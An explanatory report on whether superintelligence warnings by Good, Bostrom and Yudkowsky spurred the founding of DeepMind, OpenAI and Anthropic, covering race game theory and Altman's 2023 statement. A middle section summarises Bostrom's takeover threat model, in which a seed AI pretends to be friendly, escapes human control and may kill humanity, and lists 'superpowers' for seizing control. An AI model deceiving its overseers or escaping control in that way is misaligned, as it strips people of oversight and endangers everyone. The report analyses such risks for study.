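# Whether warnings about superintelligence drew people into building it

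## The warnings, the builders and the claim that connects them

For more than seventy years, scientists, philosophers and novelists have argued that people may one day build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines would then determine humanity's future. Many of these authors wrote to urge caution. Some of their readers went on to found or fund the companies that now build the most capable AI systems. In 2023 one of those founders, Sam Altman of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known author of such warnings, had done more than anyone else to speed up the technology. The more general acceleration claim is that warnings about superintelligence caused efforts to build it to start sooner, or grow larger, than they otherwise would have.

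### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can do, though definitions vary. METR's *AGI*, a short guide by a group that tests AI systems, takes an early definition from a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology and international security. The paper describes systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging", on a par with an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person.

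Superintelligence is AI that is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) put it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He included wisdom and social skill among these fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. As a rough measure, David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, described a superintelligence as at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

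The intelligence explosion hypothesis connects AGI to superintelligence. It holds that AI able to improve AI would set off rapid, self-reinforcing progress. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine surpassing every human in all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and so on. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

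Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into three premises: people will build AI at the human level, AI above the human level will follow soon after, and superintelligence will follow soon after that. By "soon" he meant decades, which he thought conservative. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. A risk writer, someone who argues in public that advanced AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, is in effect trying to bring about disinclination or prevention. According to the acceleration claim, the warnings instead drew some of their audience into building superintelligence.

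Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines only get faster at thinking. Yudkowsky had described a speed explosion in a few lines in 1996. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that the workers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling then takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …), by which point speed has passed every finite limit. Infinite speed is physically impossible, as Chalmers noted, though an enormous gain may still be possible.

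Early forecasts gave dates that were too soon. Good expected his machine by 2000. Yudkowsky expected the singularity, a common name for the intelligence explosion, by 2021, and later disowned the estimate. There is now some evidence of the loop in practice. METR reported in November 2026 that AI models inside the company Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in late 2025, mostly because AI agents were helping with the research.

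The mathematician Alan Turing saw danger before Good did. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes his 1951 remark that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) combined worry about control with an appeal to build early. It began with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." An article at Gizmodo points out that people who quote the paper usually leave this sentence out. They also tend to drop Good's condition on the "last invention" line, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

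### The people and organisations

Yudkowsky is a self-taught decision theorist. TIME (2023) describes him as one of the founders of AI alignment, the field of making AI systems do what their creators want. In 2000 he set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and now wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

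By MIRI's own account, its founders' goal in 2000 was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Early that year, Yudkowsky published "The Singularitarian Principles", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A singularitarian is someone who expects machine superintelligence to transform the world and wants to bring it about. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Within about three years he decided that this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment. This history complicates any claim about his influence, because people who read him in 2000 found him advocating building superintelligence, while by 2008 he was writing about its risks.

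Bostrom, who taught at Oxford, brought the warning to a general audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Raffi Khatchadourian profiled him for the New Yorker in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), asking whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had already reached a wide audience with a far more hopeful book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

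Peter Thiel, a technology investor, gave money to the Singularity Institute's annual conference and later to DeepMind. Keach Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, argues that Yudkowsky deeply influenced Thiel's early AI investments.

Three companies appear throughout this report. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to create general-purpose AI, and Google bought it in 2014. Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in late 2015. In 2021, a group of OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, as reported by Windows Central, Musk, Altman and Sutskever started OpenAI because they did not trust Hassabis with the power that AGI would bring.

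### The texts and the companies in order

| Year | Texts and statements | Institutes and companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good describes the intelligence explosion | |
| 1993 | The novelist Vernor Vinge publishes "The Coming Technological Singularity" | |
| 1998 | Bostrom defines superintelligence | |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky publishes "The Singularitarian Principles" | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
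| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* | |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky publishes a long essay on AI as a global risk | |
| 2010 | Chalmers analyses the argument for academic philosophers | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2015 | | Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI |
| 2018 | OpenAI publishes its charter | |
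| 2021 | | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| 2023 | Yudkowsky calls for a worldwide halt; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement on the risk of extinction | Google merges DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Meta creates a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| 2026 | METR reports that AI agents are speeding up research at Anthropic | |

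The early texts came before the companies, which fits the acceleration claim but proves little. DeepMind was founded forty-five years after Good's paper, and computers became vastly faster in that time, which would have tempted people to try to build AGI whatever anyone had written.

The warnings also had a small audience. Chalmers observed in 2010 that academics had mostly ignored the singularity, and that it was discussed mainly in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. An audience that small could have influenced a few founders and funders, if they were in it, but hardly a whole scientific field. The acceleration claim therefore depends more on particular people than on general opinion.

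### Persuasion, motive and timing

The acceleration claim joins three separate claims about cause and effect, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Persuasion comes first, when a warning convinces a reader that AGI would be immensely powerful. To show that this happened, one has to find the idea in the text and establish that the reader got it there. The best evidence would be something the reader wrote at the time, such as a letter, blog post or email, ideally from someone who had previously thought otherwise. Recollections from years later are weaker evidence, because founders polish the stories of how their companies began. One also has to rule out other sources of the belief, which is hard because Kurzweil's book and a great deal of science fiction were sold in the same shops.

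Motive is the step in which believing that AGI would be powerful leads some readers to build it. The useful evidence for this step is what founders and investors told one another while they were deciding. Sam Alton, in *The end is nigh*, reports that Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. This testimony is relevant, but it is second-hand, and Altman gave it long after the decision.

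OpenAI's charter is weaker evidence of its founders' motives than it looks. In it, the company worries that AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. Within a few lines, it also insists that it must be at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities" itself, because advocacy alone would not be enough. But OpenAI published the charter more than two years after its founding, so the document records how the company justified its course by then and cannot show what moved the founders in 2015. A fair test of motive also has to count the readers of the warnings who went into safety research or left AI altogether instead.

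The claim about timing, that the builders' work brings AGI sooner than it would otherwise have come, is the hardest to establish. It depends on what would have happened if nobody had written the warnings, which no document can show directly. It can help to have evidence about who else was trying to build AGI, what the available chips and algorithms allowed, and where the same people and money would have gone instead.

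Altman told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. If the field was that empty, each new laboratory made a larger difference. But Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for at least $400 million, so one of the world's richest companies was already paying for the work. As the founder of a rival, Altman also has some interest in remembering the field as emptier than it was.

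Altman recruited Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition. But a researcher of that rank would surely have kept working on neural networks somewhere, so anyone making the claim must also show that his years at OpenAI brought AGI closer than the same years elsewhere would have. If the warnings brought in some builders but slowed others down, through caution or regulation, that slowing must be subtracted from the effect.

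### Four views

People hold roughly four views of this history. The first is that the warnings sped up AGI, because ambitious people learned from them how much power was at stake. The second is that the builders were following optimists such as Kurzweil, who spread the promise of AGI, and not the risk writers. The third is that the builders would have come anyway, because better hardware, better methods and the prospect of profit were reason enough. The fourth is that AI companies use the warnings as sales talk, to make their products seem more powerful than they are.

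Each of these views rejects a different part of the claim. People who credit the optimists can accept that belief in AGI's power drew people in, and deny only that the warnings produced that belief. Those who think the builders would have come anyway can accept that every founder read Bostrom and took him seriously, and deny only that this changed when AGI arrives. The sales-talk view reverses the causation, with companies that already want to build AGI making use of the warnings. Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, treats "AGI" as a driver of investment and sales and as a tool for marketing and recruitment. He adds that OpenAI was thinking about profit from the start, though it had no discernible business model.

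The views can also be right about different periods. Sales talk may explain much of what companies said in 2023 but very little of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, when he had no such product to sell.

Whether the warnings are true is a separate question from what they caused. MIRI regards human extinction as the default outcome of building superintelligence, and anyone who agrees has reason to regret any acceleration. Someone who mainly expects cures for disease and an end to poverty, which Chalmers listed among the possible benefits, might welcome it. Neither judgement is evidence about what motivated Thiel or Altman. A warning can attract builders even if it is mistaken, as long as they believe superintelligence would be powerful. A correct warning that attracts builders is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

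## How a warning about superintelligence describes a prize

A writer who argues that superintelligence could destroy humanity has to explain how a machine would gain that much power. A reader who wants power can accept the explanation and disregard the conclusion. I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom wrote two of the best-known explanations, nearly fifty years apart. Good expected humankind in general to benefit, whereas Bostrom described what a single winner could do.

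### Good's machine, with and without its condition

Good ends his argument for an intelligence explosion by saying that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat reprints the line in full in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

Good made the whole benefit of the machine depend on its telling people how to control it. Barrat takes this to mean that Good doubted people would work it out for themselves. The condition is nearly circular, because people could safely rely on a machine's advice about its own restraints only if it were already docile.

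Two reference websites, organism.earth in *All quotes from Irving John Good's* and History of Information in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, omit the condition by ending the quotation at "ever make". Scientific American printed the whole quotation in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Good himself left the condition out of another sentence that organism.earth reproduces, in which he predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century and would be the last invention people need make. The novelist Vernor Vinge quoted both statements in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and remarked that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea.

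Without the condition, the sentence is a promise that people will make one invention and the machine will make all the rest. Dropping the condition also changes the meaning of "first", because the first machine is then simply the one to build rather than the one that might get out of hand.

Good even estimated roughly what an ultraintelligent machine would cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that, if people could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. An investor who believed this would expect the second half of the budget to produce nearly all of the return. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications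 of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had guessed that the machines would arrive in 1978 and had called them "cheap at the price".

In the 1962 chapter, Good wrote that there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would confer, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. He called this "a possible route to world government". The idea of one machine with authority over the whole world is at least that old, but in Good's version, no one gains that authority by building the machine first.

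### The singleton

The winner would be a singleton, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

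The definition is deliberately broad. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Each would be able to solve coordination problems for the whole world, such as stopping an arms race. People living under a singleton might be as free to pursue their own goals as citizens of a liberal state are now.

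Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One route starts with a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, the engineering of materials atom by atom. Whoever had a decisive lead in either technology could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. With good enough surveillance and mind control, the resulting order might last forever.

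He intended this analysis for people thinking about humanity's future, and he was frank about the dangers. If one country adopts ruinous policies, its people can emigrate, and other countries can overtake it or set a better example. Nobody could correct a bad singleton in these ways. He also listed outcomes that a good singleton would prevent. In one of them, a state, an elite group or an individual gains a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and uses it to seize enormous resources. An ambitious reader could learn from that warning that one person might win.

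### Why there might be only one winner

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this route into a detailed argument. Katja Grace's online reading group guide, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), summarises the relevant chapter. The chapter's central term is "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project gains one if its capability gets far enough ahead of everyone else's. The chapter therefore compares the length of the leader's head start with the length of the "takeoff" from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

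To gauge how large a head start the leading project might have, Bostrom looked at six technology races of the twentieth century. The gap between the superpowers was 49 months for the atomic bomb, about one month for putting a person into space, and 60 months for missiles carrying several warheads, each with its own target. If a takeoff lasts only days, any of these gaps would let the leader finish before the next project begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

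The intermediate case is less obvious, and Bostrom worked through an example. Suppose that the takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. Suppose also that each project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover only in month 15. Both projects are in takeoff together for half a year, but the leader reaches superintelligence three months before its rival's rapid growth begins.

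This result assumes that progress speeds up towards the end. If both systems improved at a steady pace, the follower would be halfway through its takeoff when the leader finished, and its position would be far less hopeless. The argument for a single winner is therefore only as strong as the arguments that there will be an intelligence explosion and that the leader's methods will not leak. On leaks, Bostrom argued that human organisations lose secrets through disgruntled employees, whom competitors can poach or bribe, but that an AI system's parts need not have interests of their own.

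A group that has the advantage may also choose not to use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and perhaps could have imposed a world order. It did not, although Bertrand Russell and others advocated launching or threatening a first strike. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to turn such an advantage into a singleton.

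### What the winner could do

The next chapter of the book covers what a superintelligence could do with its abilities. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom considered most useful for taking control of the world: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He counted an ability as a superpower only if the AI was substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined.

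The largest figures in the book are for space colonisation. Bostrom estimated that a winner who colonised space could use enough matter and energy for at least about 10⁸⁵ computational operations, which he equated to 10⁵⁸ human lives run as computer emulations. He argued that a singleton could achieve most of this with abilities like those people already have, as long as it was patient, careful about existential risks and had no opponents. If that is right, the difficult part is becoming the only power.

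But in Bostrom's account the power belongs to the machine. In the takeover scenario that *Superintelligence 8* outlines, researchers build a "seed AI" that keeps getting better at improving itself. It then makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing all humans at the outset so that they cannot resist, and the researchers lose everything along with the rest of humanity.

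Anyone who reads these chapters as a description of a prize has to change the story so that the machine follows its builder's orders. That change can be small. The book's abstract describes *Superintelligence* as a book about machines that could become "extremely powerful, possibly beyond our control". A reader who is confident about control can ignore the last four words and still agree with nearly everything Bostrom wrote about power.

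### From "the first system decides" to "be first"

It takes five beliefs to turn the warning into a reason for building:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and may come within the reader's working life.
2. The first system to get there will pull far ahead of all others.
3. The people who build that system will decide what it does.
4. If the reader does not build it, someone else will.
5. It would be better for the reader to have this power than for the other builder to have it.

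Good argued that superintelligence was possible, and Bostrom argued that the first such system might gain a large lead over others. Neither assumed that its builders would control what it does. Readers' beliefs about rivals depend on what they know of the world, and almost everyone trusts themselves more than a competitor. A reader who thinks a careless rival would be dangerous can present building superintelligence first as a safety measure.

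The founder of a small company would find some encouragement in Bostrom's book. Bostrom could not rule out that a lone hacker would build the decisive system, and he thought a small team's chances were better if the field had published most of its earlier work. He also suggested that activists who wanted to reduce the danger should plan for situations in which governments were not yet paying attention, because private individuals would have the most influence then. By the same reasoning, a founder would do well to start early. But Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project that seemed close to a takeoff, so a company might do all the work and then lose the prize to its own government.

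A company could follow this reasoning without wanting world domination. Grace pointed out that a successful project could sell its product instead of hoarding it, and that one choice would probably be obviously better at the time. In her example, the inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret hoping to seize power.

For a state, the fear of losing matters at least as much as the hope of winning. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing in order to criticise it. Advocates of racing, some of whom now work in or near governments, assume that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who has that advantage, and that another state is racing or soon will be.

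The paper expresses the result as a table of payoffs for two states. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it comes from the assumption that falling behind means subjection.

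### When building pays

A prize of this kind exists only if the winner can control the system, and control is what the warnings put in doubt. A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a builder gains V if the system stays under control and loses L if it does not, and let c be the chance that it stays under control. Not building is worth zero. Building then pays on average when

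cV − (1 − c)L > 0, which is the same as c > L/(V + L).

If the loss is as large as the gain (L = V), the threshold is V/2V, or 50 per cent. If the loss is nine times the gain (L = 9V), it is 9V/10V, or 90 per cent.

Suppose a risk writer and a founder who has read the warning agree about V and agree that L = V. The risk writer puts the chance of control at 20 per cent, so for the writer, building is worth 0.2V − 0.8V, a loss of 0.6V. The founder trusts the company's engineers and privately puts the chance at 70 per cent, so for the founder, building is worth 0.7V − 0.3V, a gain of 0.4V.

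Suppose the warning then convinces the founder that the gain and the loss are both ten times larger than the founder thought. The threshold stays at 50 per cent, but the expected gain is now ten times as large, and building looks better than anything else the founder could do with the same time and money. A warning that convinces people that the stakes are higher, without changing their estimate of the odds, can therefore make confident readers more eager to build. To deter this founder, the risk writer would have to lower the founder's estimate of c or show that the loss is much greater than the gain. If L = 9V and the chance of control is 70 per cent, the expected value of building is 0.7V − 2.7V, or −2V.

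This calculation includes only the founder's own loss, which may be far smaller than everyone's. If a failure would cost humanity 9V, but the founder counts only personal ruin or death and values that loss at V, the founder will build at any chance of success above 50 per cent, while the rest of the world would want at least 90 per cent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a legal version of this problem. A firm can lose no more than its assets, so it has less reason to take care when the damage it might cause exceeds them.

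Trout also finds overconfidence and the "winner's curse" in the young AI industry, with its many venture-backed startups. The winner's curse is the tendency for the highest bidder in an auction to be someone who has overestimated the value of the goods. A warning can have a similar effect on its readers. Suppose that building would be a mistake, and that ten capable people read the warning, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of overestimating c by enough to go ahead. The chance that at least one of them builds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so the warning may produce a builder even if most readers respond as the writer hoped.

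Rivals lower the threshold further. If someone else may build the system anyway, staying out no longer guarantees safety. Suppose that the rival would keep control half the time, that the founder would get nothing from a rival's success, and that the founder would suffer the full loss L from a rival's failure. Suppose too that by building first the founder would forestall the rival. These are the chances of control that the founder would then need:

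| Chance that the rival builds anyway | Threshold if L = V | Threshold if L = 9V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| Certain | 25% | 45% |

With L = 9V, the founder who estimates a 70 per cent chance of control had good reason to stay out when nobody else was building. The same founder builds once a rival is as likely as not to build. A founder who is certain that the rival will build, and who thinks both teams are equally able to control the system, should build however small the chance of control is. The danger is the same either way, and the founder can win V only by building.

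In 1962 Good had expected the American and Russian machines to settle their differences by merging, but he later took a bleak view of this kind of competition. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he recalled writing that human survival depended on building the machine early. He now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

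### Whether the prize is real

Critics have questioned the prize on several grounds, including whether power grows in proportion to intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, noted that Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity, though a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

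The researcher Paul Christiano accepted that AI could be very powerful but disputed the idea that a single group would win. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, he argued that new technologies normally spread. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage is overwhelming, and it usually earns more by selling the technology than by hiding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

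One commenter replied that the team would not have to outproduce the world, since controlling the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. Christiano thought a dominant company was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to conquer anyone. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. They disagree mainly about how fast and how surprising the change would be. Surprise seems harder to count on now than in 2014, because governments and many companies are watching the leading developers closely.

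Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the objection to rival states. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but that does not mean it could dominate one at level 29. The leader therefore needs a large gap, and rivals can keep it small in several ways. They can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's. They can steal the leader's model, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say AI companies cannot yet prevent a determined state from doing. If they expect to lose everything, they can sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them.

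Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle, because a state that can still destroy its rival's cities is hard to dominate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a disagreement about whether AI could remove this obstacle. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

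The main reply to all of this is the possibility of an intelligence explosion. If each AI system quickly builds a better one, a lead of one level could soon become a lead of fifteen, before rivals have time to steal or sabotage anything. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half saw at least an even chance that, once AI outperforms people at most tasks, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years.

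Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that an intelligence explosion would not secure the prize even if it happened. A builder has a decisive strategic advantage only while it controls the system, and very fast, incautious development makes losing control more likely. This is the strongest argument against the prize, because it applies even if Bostrom was right about takeoff. To win, a builder needs a takeoff fast enough to shut out rivals and must keep control of the system throughout, which the speed makes harder. A slower takeoff would give builders time to learn control but would let rivals catch up.

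The two authors then cut the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe. They also cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as when neither races, because winning may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is correct in the strict sense, but with these numbers a state still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better (1 instead of 0) if the other state races. The revised table alone therefore does not show that racing serves no one.

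Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their case more on the claim that each state's choice affects the other's. They argue that a state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, while one that holds back can use agreements, inspections and deterrence to keep its rival from starting. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, but they consider such certainty unrealistic. In 2025 they judged that no real race to AGI had yet begun.

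Racing a determined rival can also be a mistake if it makes both sides careless. Suppose a rival working alone would keep control half the time, but the winner of a race would keep control only 40 per cent of the time, and each side is equally likely to win. If L = 9V, staying out brings an expected loss of 4.5V. Racing brings an expected gain of 0.2V and an expected loss of 5.4V, for a net loss of 5.2V, so staying out is better. If L = V, the expected net loss is 0.5V from staying out and 0.4V from racing, so racing is better. Two people can therefore agree about the rival and about how haste affects safety, but disagree about racing because they differ over how bad a failure would be.

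If the critics are right that no one would gain a decisive advantage, V shrinks but does not vanish, because a company without one would still have products to sell. Where L equals the original V, cutting the gain to a tenth raises the threshold for building from 50 to about 91 per cent, although control would presumably be easier in a world where no system pulls far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that without such an advantage there is no finishing line, and a country that falls behind can catch up later.

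## Sam Altman's 2023 statement and the view that warnings sped up AGI

The best-known version of the claim that warnings sped up AGI is a post Sam Altman put on Twitter on 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), a newsletter item from the same month, reproduces it. Altman wrote, "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "certainly" got many of "us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get its funding when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of ideas people can support in public without seeming like cranks), and "was critical in the decision to start openai, etc." He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

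Altman's wording was more careful than some retellings of it. He marked the comparison with everyone else as an opinion and used "certainly" only for the specific claims. Transformer's *Book Review*, a review of the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025, drops the "IMO" and presents the comparison as something Altman "observed". Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, introduces Yudkowsky as someone who Altman thinks "deserves a Nobel Prize". Altman had only called this possible, and he had named the Peace Prize, while Farrell's wording makes it sound like a prize for science.

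The two men hardly knew each other. In December 2022 Yudkowsky told Altman on Twitter that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. Later in February 2023 Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, which TIME thought an unlikely pairing. Smoking Robot wondered whether the picture was real, and took it as Altman's answer to Yudkowsky's recent appearance on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, where Yudkowsky had talked about AI killing everyone. Altman's statement came before both the photograph and the podcast, so it was not a reply to either. He could have been answering older provocations, such as Yudkowsky's April 2022 announcement that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity", which put humanity's chance of survival at zero.

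### Praise, mockery or both

Several writers see malice in the statement, which credited Yudkowsky with bringing AGI closer even though he expects it to kill everyone. Émile Torres (2024), in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, thinks Altman was partly trolling Yudkowsky, and Transformer describes Altman as "twisting the knife".

But Altman also had a theory that speeding up AGI would serve humanity, and he gave it as the reason for the Nobel remark. OpenAI set out the same theory that month in a public statement of its plans. The theory depends on the "timeline", meaning the number of years until somebody builds AGI, and on the speed of the takeoff that follows. The timeline can be short or long, and the takeoff can be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was a short timeline with a slow takeoff.

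A slow takeoff is attractive because it gives people time to find mistakes and adapt. The reason for preferring a short timeline is less obvious and depends on computer chips. If researchers work out how to build AGI while chips are scarce, they can run only a few copies, and further progress has to wait for new factories. If they work it out twenty years later, when fast chips are plentiful, they can run millions of copies in the first week, and the takeoff may be very fast. OpenAI also thought that coordination would be easier on a short timeline.

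If all this is right, someone who brings AGI forward makes the dangerous kind of takeoff less likely, and a peace prize is not an absurd reward. But people who hurry towards AGI also buy chips, and their spending pays for more chip factories. An early race could build up the same stock of hardware that, under this theory, makes a dangerous takeoff more likely.

Altman's other remarks also fit a sincere reading. In December 2022 he tweeted that there would be "scary moments" on the way to AGI, but that the benefits made the challenges well worth overcoming, according to a press article reposted on a blog (digitalwalaindia, *Open AI Dangerous Technology*, 2023). In September 2026 he returned to the Peace Prize, saying that the American and Chinese presidents would both win it for a deal on AI development, and that even some shared standards and testing would be a wonderful achievement (Ma,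 *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, 2026). This time he linked the prize to coordination rather than speed, though OpenAI saw a short timeline as partly a means to coordination.

Altman may well have meant the praise and also enjoyed knowing it would hurt. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so anyone who agrees with him would take the same words as an accusation.

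### Five assertions in one statement

The statement contains five assertions, and some of them are far easier to support than others.

| What Altman asserted | What would make it true | How Altman could know |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested in AGI | Several later builders took AGI seriously because of him, and would otherwise have done so later or never | From his own case and from what colleagues told him |
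| He helped DeepMind get funding | Without him, DeepMind would have found its first money later, or found less | Second-hand |
| He was critical in the decision to start OpenAI | Without his influence, the founders would have decided against it, or decided later | First-hand |
| He did more than anyone to accelerate AGI | Removing him from history would delay AGI by longer than removing any other person | Only by judgement |
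| He might deserve the Peace Prize | Earlier AGI makes the world safer | Not yet |

"Interested" is the vaguest word in Altman's statement. Commenters on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that starts from the statement, discussed whether early LessWrong had influenced Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. One recalled that it had. Another replied that Legg had commented on Yudkowsky's earlier blog and received prize money from the Singularity Institute, but had also popularised the term "AGI" himself and written technical papers on machine intelligence. This commenter thought Legg and Yudkowsky had come out of the same small scene, and was not sure that one had influenced the other. If they did share that background, they would have agreed about AGI's importance even without reading each other.

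"Critical" is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the founders might not have gone ahead without Yudkowsky. He and Altman had apparently never met when OpenAI started, so any influence he had on Altman must have come through his writing or through other people. One of those people may have been Greg Brockman, another founder, who according to Transformer was an avid reader of Yudkowsky when young.

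The claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone" is stronger than the claim that he helped, which requires only that he brought AGI forward by some amount. He would have to have done more than every other candidate. The strong ones include the engineers at Nvidia who turned graphics chips into machines for training neural networks, the executives at Google and Microsoft who paid for the computing, and Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on neural networks through decades in which most of his colleagues had given up on them.

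In fairness to Altman, he was comparing people rather than causes. The chip industry as a whole surely did more for AGI than any essayist, but most chip engineers had colleagues who could have done the same work a little later. AGI was a small field in 2010, so one energetic person may have been harder to replace.

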